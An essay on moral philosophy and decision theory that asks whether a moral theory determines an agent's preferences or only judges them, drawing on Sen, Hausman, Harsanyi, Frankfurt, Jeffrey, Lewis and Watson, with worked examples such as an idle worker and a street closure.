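# Whether a moral theory determines an agent's preferences, or only the standards it judges its own preferences by

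## The question, and three meanings of "determine"

A moral theory is a systematic account of which acts, motives or outcomes are right or good, and why. A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. Philosophers disagree about how the two connect. One view is that a moral theory determines what the person who holds it prefers, or at least ought to prefer. A rival view is that it supplies only a standard for judging whether the preferences a person already has are good or bad. The dispute draws on ethics, metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true) and decision theory (the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences combine in its choices). It matters to anyone who hopes to predict an agent's conduct from the morality it professes.

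Both views appear in a short exchange on LessWrong, a rationality and philosophy forum, in the comments on the post *A confusion about deontology and consequentialism*. One commenter suggested that a person who denies that there are moral facts can still have a moral theory, provided it has the form "if you value A, B and C, then you value D". Another objected that drawing such conclusions doesn't require a moral theory, because moral theories exist "to tell us what preferences to have". The first commenter answered that this might be true of the other commenter's theories but wasn't true of his own. He was happy with theories about which moral values he and other people already had.

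The objector and his opponent argued over two cases. The first is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that wants only more paperclips. The objector argued that anyone can recognize that making paperclips would better satisfy its preferences without committing to a moral view. The second case was his own. He wrote that he should be working but did not want to, so he was on the forum, relaxing and discussing philosophy. He considered this a minor wrong, since he believed he had an obligation to support his family and was acting on a preference that conflicted with it. He asked whether his opponent had ever been in that position.

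The idle worker meant his story to support the claim that moral theories tell people what to prefer. The story is also fairly good evidence that people can accept a moral theory and still prefer something else. Both readings are reasonable, which suggests that "tell" and "determine" refer to more than one relation.

Part of the disagreement is about what "moral theory" means. A theory of which values a person has belongs to psychology, and it can be accurate even if those values are dreadful. Philosophers usually mean something else by the term. But someone could give up the psychological usage and still maintain that a moral theory, in the philosophers' sense, leaves preferences unchanged.

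### The main families of moral theory

Julia Driver, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), describes moral theorizing as the attempt to give a systematic account of morality. She takes morality, at its most minimal, to be a set of norms that govern how people act towards one another and that carry special weight or authority. One task of a moral theory, though she notes that this is somewhat controversial, is to give an account of right action by stating a criterion of rightness (what makes an act right) and explaining why acts that meet it are right.

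The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties such as rightness depend only on consequences. The best-known version is classic utilitarianism, on which an act is right if and only if it yields a greater total of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone, than any other act open to the agent at the time. Deontological theories judge choices by something other than the states of affairs they bring about. In the most familiar kind, some choices are wrong however good their results. Alexander and Moore, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), add that such theories require each agent to obey the norms, but not to maximize how often people obey them. Virtue ethics starts from character. In one common formulation, the right act is the one a virtuous person would characteristically perform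 in the circumstances.

Hursthouse and Pettigrove (2003), in *Virtue ethics*, compare the three theories on a case in which somebody obviously needs help. A utilitarian will point out that helping maximizes well-being, a deontologist that it follows a moral rule such as "Do unto others as you would be done by", and a virtue ethicist that it would be charitable or benevolent. All three recommend helping here, but they differ about what makes it right.

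They also differ in how much they cover. Alexander and Moore class deontology and its consequentialist rivals together as theories that guide and assess choices, and set them apart from theories about what kind of person to be. Hursthouse and Pettigrove's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a virtue as a settled disposition to value, feel and desire in certain ways as well as to choose and act. So a theory of the virtues has to address an agent's desires, while a theory of right choice can leave them out. If a theory says only "keep your promises", a man who keeps his promise resentfully, wishing he had never made it, has done everything the theory requires.

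### Prescribing, producing and representing preferences

The claim that a moral theory determines preferences could mean that the theory prescribes them, that it produces them, or that it can be represented as a preference order.

A theory prescribes a preference if, according to the theory, the agent ought to have it. In Driver's example from virtue ethics, being a good mother involves preferring the well-being of one's own children, and a truly impartial mother would be a very bad one. The theory requires the preference itself, not just the conduct that flows from it. Some theories tie conduct and preference even more closely. In Douglas Portmore's "commonsense consequentialism", as Driver describes it, what an agent must do depends on her reasons for acting, which depend in turn on what she has reason to prefer or desire. Whether a theory prescribes a given preference depends on the theory's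 content and what follows from it, not on what people are like.

A theory produces a preference in someone if accepting the theory causes a change in what that person wants. This can be true of one believer and not another, and the effect can vary in strength. Accepting the theory might always be enough to create the preference, or it might only incline the person slightly toward it. People who say a moral theory "determines" what its adherents want seem to mean something close to the strong version.

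A theory is representable as a preference order if there is a single ranking of options in which the acts the theory permits are exactly the highest-ranked available ones in every situation. Several philosophers have argued that any moral theory, or any plausible one, can be represented in roughly this way, with outcomes as the things ranked, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism also cites a dissenting paper. Even where such a ranking exists, it describes the theory's structure and need not be part of the agent's psychology. In an example from the LessWrong post *Deontology for Consequentialists*, someone has made a promise to some reindeer. She may keep it because she promised, which is a fact about the past, but the same behaviour can be redescribed as avoiding a future outcome in which the reindeer's vengeful spirits haunt her for breaking it. The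 post warns that an agent who responds to something prior to the act may look, even to herself, as if she is pursuing a result.

The idle worker believes he ought to be supporting his family, and he treats his preference for relaxing as out of line with that belief. Yet he still prefers relaxing, and he acts on that preference. His moral view therefore prescribes a preference for working but does not produce one.

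A single honest report like his is enough to refute the claim that accepting a moral view always suffices for the preference it prescribes. His moral view may still have given him some inclination towards his desk, even though a stronger one outweighed it. The case also leaves open that acceptance usually shifts preferences, or shifts them a good deal.

The strong version of production could be saved by saying that he does not really accept the obligation, since if he did he would be working. But then "accepts" partly means "prefers accordingly", and we learn nothing from the claim about what believing a moral theory does to anyone. A commenter elsewhere in the *A confusion about deontology and consequentialism* thread made a similar move when faced with the objection that, on his account of morality, nobody could act on their preferences and yet act wrongly. He replied that this would follow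 only if morality were the sole process in human decisions and those decisions alone settled what the body does, and he thought both conditions clearly false. He kept a narrower claim, that nobody can act on their own true *moral* preferences and act wrongly by their own evaluation. A closely related claim sounded to him almost like a tautology, which is understandable, since a preference counts as "truly moral" here only if it already agrees with the person's moral evaluation.

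The ranking that represents a moral theory can also differ from the dispositions the theory prescribes. A utilitarian ranks outcomes impartially, so a stranger's child counts for as much as one's own. Yet Peter Railton, whose position Driver summarizes, argues that personal relationships are good for people and do not consist in explicit attempts to maximize the good. It is therefore likely to be good, even by the impartial ranking, for people to develop partial dispositions and pay special attention to those they love. Annette Baier thought that norms in the form of virtues might resist being put in any hierarchy. If she was right, a morality could prescribe a great many desires without having a single ranking that represents it.

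### Truth, acceptance and compliance

The phrase "a moral theory" can also cause confusion, because it matters whether the theory is true, whether the agent accepts it, and whether the agent follows it. A theory is true if the acts it classes as right are right, and for the reasons it gives. (Those who deny that there are moral facts can draw the same distinction with another term, such as "best supported".) An agent accepts a theory by believing it, and follows it, or complies with it, when the agent's acts meet the theory's criterion.

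A moral theory can be true even if no one accepts it. Most consequentialists offer overall utility as a criterion of rightness, not as a method for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism compares this to golf, where the laws of physics govern the ball's flight but golfers need not calculate forces while planning a shot. It also compares it to investment, where the criterion of a good stock is its total return but the best method may still be to buy an index fund. A criterion can even be self-effacing, meaning that people would meet it more often if they did not guide themselves by it. That is awkward for anyone who wants to spread the theory, but it does not show that the theory is false.

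The Effective Altruism Forum post *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* makes the claim in its title about one version of deontology. It argues that each of us has most reason to prefer that other people act on the aims we all share, whatever special reasons they have of their own. If the argument works, it gives us grounds to regret that version of deontology, but showing that the theory is false would take a separate argument.

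What it means to accept a moral theory is unsettled. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Brad Hooker asks whether it involves consciously trying to use the theory. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, the classic utilitarians, all denied that their principle called for calculating the expected value of each alternative in everyday life and then picking the best, and it would be odd to conclude that they did not accept it. Hooker allows that it might seem natural to expect such calculation from someone who accepts act-consequentialism.

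An agent can fail to comply with a moral theory even when nothing is wrong with what she wants. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of consequentialism, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies in a freak accident on the way. If only actual consequences count, Alice acted wrongly, although she meant well and could not have known. An agent can also comply with a theory without accepting it. A clerk who keeps his promises purely for fear of dismissal complies with a theory that requires him to keep them, even if he thinks the theory is nonsense.

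These distinctions bear on the three meanings of "determine". A true moral theory that nobody has yet thought of could prescribe preferences to everyone alive without producing any. A theory produces preferences only if people accept it, and a false theory can do this as well as a true one. Compliance is poor evidence that a theory is true or that anyone accepts it, as the clerk shows.

### The claim that a theory only judges preferences

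The weak version of the view that a moral theory only judges preferences is that people often fail to want what they think they should. No one denies this. A stronger version is as follows.

1. A moral theory consists of criteria for what is right or good, with an explanation of why they hold.
2. An agent can know that one of its preferences fails such a criterion and keep the preference.
3. What the agent prefers, once it knows this, depends on how much it cares about meeting the criterion compared with everything else it cares about.
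4. Accepting the theory does not fix how much the agent cares. Two people can accept the same theory, word for word, and differ in this respect.
5. So the theory does not determine the agent's preferences. It settles only how they measure up.

The idle worker is an instance of premise 2. Premise 3 is compatible even with motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it, because other motivations may be stronger. Premise 4 is the most open to challenge, since a theory could include the missing concern by adding that an agent ought to care about morality above all else. The defender has a good answer, which is that this adds one more criterion, and the worker can know that he fails it too and carry on relaxing. Adding a further requirement to care about *that* requirement only repeats the problem.

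This argument seems to me hard to resist when applied to production in its strong sense, but it is much less effective against prescription. A defender of the argument will say that "you ought to prefer working" is just a verdict on the preference for relaxing, so that to prescribe is only to judge. This reply has some merit, but it overlooks the authority that moral norms are widely thought to have. A person who is too short for a basketball team fails a standard, but nobody thinks he has done anything he had reason not to do. The worker, however, thinks he has done something wrong. Driver notes that R. M. Hare held that the function of a theory's moral principles is to guide action. Even without going as far as Hare, one can think that a standard with authority over an agent gives the agent a reason to change. Anyone who says that a theory *only* judges must either deny that authority or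 show that it is just a further standard, which the agent may also decline to care about.

The only reply left to a believer in strong production is to question whether the worker prefers relaxing. He chose to relax, and he says he did not want to work. But people also say that about tasks they would put first if they weighed everything they care about. Perhaps he would put his family first and is failing to act accordingly. Whether we can describe him this way depends on what we count as a preference.

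## What a preference is: a choice, a desire or an overall ranking

An agent can prefer one option to another in the sense that it would choose that option, that it wants or enjoys it more, or that it ranks it higher after counting everything it cares about. These usually agree, so people use one word for all three. They differ when somebody believes he ought to do one thing but feels like doing another, as the idle worker does.

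### The idle worker's three rankings

Economists call preference in the choice sense "revealed preference", an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. An agent reveals a preference for x over y if it chooses x when it could have had y instead. Its choices are consistent if there is a single ranking such that, from any set of options, the agent picks one ranked at least as high as every other. The ranking must be complete, which means it covers every pair of options, though it may contain ties. It must also be transitive, which means that if x is at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. We can extend the definition to choices the agent has never faced by asking what it would choose. The definition should also exclude reflexes, since a man who snatches his hand from a hot stove has not chosen anything.

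Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, pointed out that this definition excludes very little. If economists define a person's utility as a number attached to the revealed ranking, then people can fail to maximize their own utility only by choosing inconsistently, whether they are egoists, altruists or class-conscious militants. Sen thought the approach presumed too little, because people can also give evidence of their preferences without choosing, for instance by talking about them. He thought it also presumed too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one.

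In the desire sense, an agent prefers x to y if it wants x more or would enjoy x more. Wanting and enjoying can diverge, as when a smoker craves a cigarette he knows he won't enjoy, but most of what follows doesn't depend on the difference.

An agent's overall ranking places x above y if the agent judges x better after counting everything it cares about. This includes moral commitments as well as things like comfort, money and curiosity, each with whatever weight the agent gives it. The ranking is a comparison, not an act, so an agent can rank x above y and still not choose x.

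The idle worker has two options, working and relaxing. His rankings are:

- In the choice sense, relaxing comes above working. He could have worked, and he went on the forum.
- In the desire sense, relaxing also comes above working. He says he did not want to work.
- His overall ranking could go either way. He calls his idleness a minor wrong, and a person can think something slightly wrong and still worth doing. But he may also think that working would be better, everything considered, and be failing to do it.

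Whether his moral view produced the preference it favours therefore depends on what "preference" means. It plainly did not produce that preference as a choice or a desire, but it may have produced it as an overall ranking. If he ranks working first, the most likely reason is his obligation to his family, since he had no wish to work for its own sake. In that case, his hours on the forum are not evidence that his morality had no effect on his preferences. If he ranks relaxing first, his other concerns outweighed his moral view in the overall ranking too.

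Whether a theory prescribes a preference also depends on the sense of "preference". If a theory of right action requires him to work, it prescribes a preference for working in the choice sense, because having that preference only means choosing to work. The theory need not also require him to *want* to work or to rank working first overall.

### Sen's argument that people choose against their preferences

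Sen criticized the assumption, which he found in much of economics, that people act only to advance their own interests. His argument relies on a distinction between three kinds of motive, which Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, list as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. In his example, if knowing that others are being tortured makes you feel sick, your concern for them is sympathy. If it doesn't make you any worse off, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen regards action from sympathy, unlike action from commitment, as egoistic in an important sense, because the sympathetic person feels better when the other person does.

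The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Traditional economic theory uses one ranking for two purposes, to describe what a person chooses and to say which options would leave that person better off.
2. A person acts from commitment when she chooses an act that she believes will leave her worse off than another act open to her.
3. People sometimes act from commitment.
4. So people sometimes choose an option that is not the highest in the ranking of what would leave them better off.
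5. If that ranking is their preference ranking, they sometimes choose against their preferences.

Sen calls this "counterpreferential choice". The definition in premise 2 concerns the welfare a person expects, so someone who harms her own interests by mistake does not count as committed. Sen also allows a broader definition, under which a person whose dutiful act is also best for her still acts from commitment if she would have done the same in at least one situation where it was not. So someone who spares herself remorse by doing her duty may still be acting from commitment, because avoiding remorse need not be her reason.

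Sen supports premise 3 with examples from fiction and ordinary life. In Bernard Shaw's play *The Devil's Disciple*, Richard Dudgeon is willing to hang in place of another man. The man's wife supposes he did it out of sympathy for her husband or love for her. Dudgeon denies both. He says he had "no motive and no interest", but could not take his own neck out of the noose and put another man's in. Sen's everyday examples are people who give strangers honest directions, vote in large elections where one vote has almost no chance of changing the result, and work harder than supervision and pay could make them.

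A less convincing case involves two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and he takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this was unfair. The second boy asks which he would have taken, and he says the small one. The second boy replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. Sen argues that if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he lost nothing, so his anger suggests that he would have taken it from commitment. That inference seems hasty, because he could be angry about the other boy's manners and not about the apple. Mark Peacock, in the *Introduction* to his book on Sen's idea of commitment, also finds that the example leaves much unclear.

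Sen's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma bears more directly on what a moral theory does to preferences. Two players each make either a selfish or an unselfish move. Suppose each gets 3 if both are unselfish and 1 if both are selfish. If only one is selfish, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by being selfish, yet two selfish players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. In laboratory experiments, people still often make the unselfish move. Sen reports that game theorists were tempted to blame the players' lack of sophistication. He suggests instead that a player may ask what preferences she would like the other player to have, and then act as if she had those preferences herself. If both players do this, they get 3 each, which both actually prefer to the 1 each they would get by being selfish.

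If this is what happens, a moral rule can govern what people do without changing their preferences (in Sen's sense). But the experiments alone cannot establish this, because players who care about fairness, and so value the fair outcome more than the table of points shows, would make the same moves. Sen accepts that choices alone cannot settle such questions and that we also need introspection and discussion.

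### Hausman's reply

The weak point is the step to 5. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog post that explains the argument, describes acting from commitment as choosing something that leads to an outcome "that we don't subjectively prefer". But premise 2 is only that the committed person expects to be worse off. The description follows from that premise only if we assume that people always prefer what would be best for themselves, and nobody who rejects egoism has any reason to grant this.

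Makins (2025) reports in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* that Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, treats preferences as evaluations of options that take into account everything the agent thinks relevant, including narrow self-interest and moral commitments. On this view, Dudgeon's preferences reflect whatever kept him from letting another man hang. If he ranked his own hanging above the alternative, he acted on his preferences, though very much against his interests. Hausman agrees with Sen that a theory of rational choice has to make room for more than self-interest, but he thinks one richer notion of preference is enough.

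Hausman rejects the revealed preference view that economists can define preferences by choices, because he treats preferences as states of mind that lead to choices only in combination with beliefs. Suppose the worker thinks that a report due tonight is due on Friday. He stays on the forum and misses the deadline, but this does not show that he ranks relaxing above meeting it.

On Sen's usage, accepting a moral theory can change what a person does without changing what she prefers. Her commitments conflict with her preferences, and her conduct is a compromise between them. On Hausman's usage, her preferences already reflect that compromise, so a moral theory that she accepts and cares about helps to determine them. The theory would determine her whole ranking only if no other consideration ever affected it, and Hausman's definition does not imply that this is true of anyone. A defender of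 revealed preference would have to say that a moral theory determines a person's preferences exactly as far as it determines her choices, which makes the question about preferences a question about conduct.

Much of the dispute between Sen and Hausman is merely verbal. Sen said that he had no strong views about the correct use of "preference". He objected to using it both for what people choose and for what is better for them, and then treating the two definitions as if they established a fact about human beings. He also thought that a single ranking could not be expected to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, sum up what she thinks ought to be done and describe what she actually does. He said that someone with no use for these distinctions would be close to "a social moron". So he distinguished a ranking by personal welfare from the ranking on which a person's choices are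 based, and proposed ranking such rankings morally. If we replace Sen's claim that Dudgeon chose against his preferences with the claim that he chose against his welfare, Hausman will agree.

One disagreement remains after the translation. In a later paper, *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen claims that a person can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even if those goals already include concern for other people. Counting her moral aims among her preferences does not answer this claim, because Sen denies that the act must serve any aim of hers. Peacock reads him this way too in his *Conclusion*. For example, a woman might keep quiet in a library because that is the rule, though she thinks the rule pointless and would be pleased if the librarians dropped it. She is not trying to achieve any result. Hausman could reply that,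 while the rule stands, she ranks keeping quiet above talking. That may well be true, but it is not obvious that the ranking explains why she follows the rule, since she may have the ranking only because she follows the rule.

Philip Pettit found it strange that Sen rejects the ordinary picture of agents as acting on their beliefs and desires, and he tries to make sense of this in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005). He suggests that Sen thinks ordinary belief-desire agents have only standing goals that fit together in a system. Deliberating from commitment, as Sen sees it, would then mean forming a new goal, perhaps for one occasion, that puts another person's good first. If Pettit is right, the committed person does have a goal, and Sen and Hausman nearly agree. His suggestion works best for cases like Dudgeon's, where somebody else's life is at stake. It fits the woman in the library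 less well, since no one's good is at stake there.

### Harsanyi's ethical preferences

John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, distinguished two sets of preferences in each person. Subjective preferences are the ones a person actually has, whether based on personal interests or anything else. Ethical preferences are the ones a person has, or would have, based only on impersonal social considerations. Harsanyi allowed that people may only rarely force themselves to take this impersonal attitude. He tests for it by asking which social situation you would choose if you didn't know your place in it and had an equal chance of occupying any place.

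If a person has an equal chance of being in anyone's place, the expected utility of a situation is the average of everyone's utilities. Harsanyi concluded, in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, that a person's impersonal preferences must rank situations by this average if they are rational, meaning that they satisfy the standard conditions for preferences between risky prospects. The result also requires utilities that we can compare between people.

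Suppose Vera runs a shop that relies on passing traffic, and her town is deciding whether to close the street to cars. Suppose also that the decision affects only Vera and four neighbours.

| | Vera | Each of four neighbours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street stays open | 10 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Street closes | 6 | 7 | 6.8 |

If Vera's subjective preference follows her own utility, which already includes any sympathy for her neighbours, she prefers that the street stay open, by 10 to 6. Her ethical preference is that it close, by 6.8 to 5.2. She can hold both preferences without contradicting herself, just as someone can think a rival is the better candidate for a job and still hope to get the job.

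Vera's overall ranking depends on both preferences and on how much she cares about the impartial verdict. In a simple model, which is not part of Harsanyi's theory, she gives the average a weight w between 0 and 1 and her own utility a weight of 1 − w. Keeping the street open is 4 points better for her, and closing it raises the average by 1.6. She therefore ranks closing higher overall if 1.6w is greater than 4(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.71. A utilitarian theory supplies the averages, but it doesn't determine how much weight Vera gives them.

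A moral theory can therefore determine ethical preferences, at least for anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions. But this is a weaker claim than it sounds, because an ethical preference is very close to a moral judgement. Vera can have an ethical preference against an option and still want it, choose it and rank it highest overall.

Sen objected that two sets of preferences are too few. In a variant of the example, closing the street would benefit Vera and raise the average but hurt the other shopkeepers, and she votes against it out of loyalty to them. Her vote follows neither her own welfare nor an impartial view. Harsanyi could count her loyalty as a subjective preference, since he allows these to rest on any basis. But then her subjective utilities would no longer measure how well off she is, and an average that includes them would no longer be an average of welfare.

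### Reluctant duty and weakness of will

A woman visits a disagreeable uncle in hospital every Sunday because she thinks she owes it to him, though she dreads each visit. She prefers to stay at home in the desire sense, but she prefers to go in the choice sense. If she thinks going is better, everything considered, she also prefers to go in the overall sense. Sen would say that she chooses against her preferences, while Hausman would say that she acts on them. Either description is acceptable if it is clear which sense is meant.

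The choice sense does worst with this case, because an economist who knew only that she visits every Sunday could not distinguish her from a niece who loves the old man's company. If the hospital cancelled visiting hours, the niece who loves his company would be disappointed and the other would be relieved. Her relief would be quite good evidence of what she wanted, even though it is not a choice.

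Weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia, is freely doing one thing while judging that another would be better, all things considered. If preferences are choices, nobody can act against their preferences at the moment of acting, so the weak-willed person looks exactly like someone who does what he thinks best. An economist might notice that the worker planned in the morning to work and did not, but this could equally be a change of mind. Sen makes the same point about testing consistency: when time passes between two choices, it is hard to tell an inconsistent person from one whose tastes have changed. The desire sense is no better. The worker did what he most wanted to do, and on that description nothing went wrong. (If he was miserable the whole time he was on the forum, as procrastinators often are, then we do have to separate wanting from enjoying.)

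Only in the overall sense of preference can we say that he ranked working first and relaxed anyway, and only if an overall ranking is the agent's judgement about which option is best, which he can fail to act on. If the ranking is instead whatever state of mind combines with his beliefs to settle what he does, he cannot act against it, just as he cannot act against a revealed preference. Hausman's account has elements of both, since he describes preferences as evaluations and also uses them to explain choices. Weakness of will forces a decision between the two, and the judgement is the better one to keep when asking how moral theories affect preferences. Otherwise, anyone who failed to do what their morality requires would, by definition, have preferred not to do it.

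Weakness of will is also different from failing to do what one thinks right. A worker who relaxes because he thinks it is the best use of his day, even though he thinks it slightly wrong, acts against his moral judgement without being weak-willed. Weakness of will can even make someone do what he thinks is right. A man who thinks it right to pay his brother's debts, but has decided, all things considered, not to, may lose his nerve when his brother rings and pay them.

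The idle worker's moral view, his wishes and his afternoon on the forum do not show which kind of person he is. One could ask him whether he would welcome a program that locked him out of the forum during working hours. If he says yes, that is some evidence that he ranks working first overall, although he might only mean that he would like to be someone who ranks it first.

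## Moral standards as preferences about one's own preferences

A wish to be someone who ranks work first is what philosophers call a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. If the idle worker's moral standard is only a wish of this kind, it is hard to distinguish between setting preferences and judging them, because judging a preference would just be having another one. If his standard is a belief, the two remain distinct.

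### Frankfurt's addicts

The usual starting point is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be his will has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

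A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he can't. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him to act, however, does have a second-order volition. He must already want to concentrate, though other desires may be stronger.

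Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical addiction, all of whom will inevitably take the drug. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may have conflicting desires and reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he does not care which of his desires moves him.

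If the idle worker wants his desire to support his family to determine what he does, he resembles the unwilling addict, except that nothing suggests he was unable to stop. This would explain how he can criticize a preference while acting on it. But it would not show that his standard is a moral one, since a politician who wants to act on his ambition rather than his kindness also has a second-order volition. Frankfurt says that such a volition need not express a moral view, and that people may form one capriciously or for no reason.

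### Jeffrey's smoker

Richard Jeffrey brought preferences of this kind into decision theory in *Preference among Preferences*, a paper in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). In Jeffrey's version of decision theory, an agent ranks propositions, which are claims that can be true or false. "I smoke" is a proposition, but so is "I prefer smoking to abstaining", so an agent can rank its own preferences in the same way as it ranks anything else. Write S for smoking, A for abstaining and > for "is preferred to". A smoker who wishes he had different tastes then has these two preferences:

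- S > A
- (A > S) > (S > A)

The smoker's two preferences do not contradict each other, because one ranks acts and the other ranks preferences. But it is hard to hold both if he cares about his preferences only because of the acts they lead to. A preference for abstaining would lead him to abstain, which he ranks below smoking, so he should be glad that he prefers to smoke.

He can avoid this if he cares what sort of person he is, apart from what he does, or if the two lines cover different stretches of time. One cigarette tonight may do him little harm, while a settled preference for smoking will probably lead to thousands more. He could then reasonably prefer tonight's cigarette and regret that preference.

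A less interesting explanation is that "prefer" means different things in the two lines. The smoker prefers smoking in the sense that he craves a cigarette, but he ranks abstaining first overall. In that case he has an ordinary conflict between what he wants and what he thinks best, which we can describe without mentioning preferences about preferences. This explanation probably fits many people who say they wish they didn't want to smoke.

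### Sen's ranking of rankings

Sen suggested that a player in the prisoner's dilemma might act as if she had preferences other than her own. In *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, Sen (1974) built a general account of morality on this idea. An agent could rank a set of possible acts, or their results, in many ways. A meta-ranking is a ranking of all these possible rankings. Sen proposed that we can think of a morality as a meta-ranking, which places some sets of preferences above others.

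Sen compared three rankings that a player might have of the dilemma's four possible results:

| Place | Selfish ranking | Assurance ranking | Other-regarding ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only she is selfish | Both are unselfish | Both are unselfish |
| 2 | Both are unselfish | Only she is selfish | Only she is unselfish |
| 3 | Both are selfish | Both are selfish | Only she is selfish |
| 4 | Only she is unselfish | Only she is unselfish | Both are selfish |

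A player who acts on the selfish ranking makes the selfish move whatever she expects from the other player. If she acts on the assurance ranking, she makes the unselfish move when she expects the other player to do the same, and otherwise the selfish one. If she acts on the other-regarding ranking, she makes the unselfish move whatever she expects. The morality Sen considers places the other-regarding ranking highest, then the assurance ranking, then the selfish one.

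A meta-ranking can rank the other sets of preferences as well as identify the morally best one. Suppose a player cannot bring herself to be generous to someone who cheats her. She will not live up to the other-regarding ranking, but Sen's morality still gives her a reason to move from the selfish ranking to the assurance ranking. Other moralities would order the three differently. Someone who thinks generosity to cheats only encourages them might put the assurance ranking first. A meta-ranking can also be incomplete and leave some pairs of rankings uncompared.

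Sen returned to the proposal in *Rational Fools* and left open whether the most moral ranking is a person's welfare ranking, the ranking she chooses by, or some other ranking.

The proposal does not settle what state of mind a moral standard is. A historian could write out the meta-ranking of a morality that nobody holds any longer, and it would represent that morality without being anyone's preference. A player might also agree that the other-regarding ranking is the best of the three but have no wish to acquire it. Economists would like to infer meta-rankings from behavior, and *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2024) looks for versions of the revealed-preference axiom that are consistent with Sen's criticisms. But an unselfish move alone doesn't show whether a player has the other-regarding ranking or is only acting as if she did.

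### Lewis on desiring to desire

David Lewis identified valuing with a preference about preferences in his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989). He held that a thing of the right category is a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This is only a schema until valuing, the category, the ideal conditions and "we" are defined. Lewis took ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, and "we" to mean the speaker and anyone else with the same dispositions to value.

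Lewis argued that valuing is desiring to desire. A thoughtful addict may desire his high and hate himself for it. He does not value the high, so valuing cannot be plain desire. Defining valuing as believing that something is a value would not help either, because Lewis's account of value would then explain value by the belief that something has it. On Lewis's view, the addict values sobriety, which he wishes he desired.

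Lewis's definition connects value with motivation, but only under several conditions. If something is a value for us, then one of us in ideal conditions will value it. If his desires are also as he desires them to be, he will desire it, and if he has no stronger conflicting desire and acts sensibly, he will pursue it. The idle worker could meet the condition for valuing work but lack the desires he desires to have. Michael Smith, whose paper in the symposium is about rightness rather than value in general, had reservations about the kind of link Lewis's theory makes between value and motivation.

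Frankfurt's physician is a problem for Lewis's definition as it stands. He desires to desire the drug because of what he would learn from the craving, but he doesn't value taking it. Lewis therefore needs to count only people who want the desire for its own sake. The restriction is reasonable, but it makes the second-order desire look less basic, since people often want a desire for its own sake because they think its object is good.

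### Watson's objection

Frankfurt and Lewis both give second-order desires a special standing. Frankfurt wanted to explain what it is for a person to identify with one of his conflicting desires, so that it is more truly his own than the others. Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires have no such standing.

1. According to Frankfurt, a person identifies with a desire by having a second-order volition in its favour.
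2. A second-order volition is itself a desire.
3. A person can have a desire and not care whether it prevails. This is as true of second-order desires as of first-order ones.
4. So a second-order volition may simply be one more competitor among the person's desires.
5. A third-order volition in favour of the second-order one would be a desire too, and the same goes for every higher order.
6. So the order of a desire does not explain why the person identifies with it, and gives it no authority over the others.

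Premise 3 is the important one. An addict might want his desire to refrain to win, but regard this wish as left over from moral lessons at school and not care whether it is ever satisfied. He is then a wanton about his second-order desires. If he takes the drug, it is hard to see why we should say that his real self lost.

Frankfurt recognized that higher-order desires might form an endless series. He answered that a person can end the series without being arbitrary by identifying *decisively* with a first-order desire. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work, the question of whether he wants to want this no longer arises. Watson replied that such a decision is arbitrary if it merely stops the series. If it does something more, the person's commitment explains the identification, rather than the order of the desire. A person can also commit himself directly to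 a course of action, without needing a higher-order desire.

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared the decision to checking a calculation. Someone who has worked through it twice and is satisfied with the answer can stop, although he could always check again. Likewise, a person who is wholehearted about a desire has found no conflict that would lead him to reconsider. In *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Smith and Sayre-McCord discuss Frankfurt's later condition that the person be satisfied with his higher-order desire. Being satisfied is not another desire, so it needs no further desire to support it.

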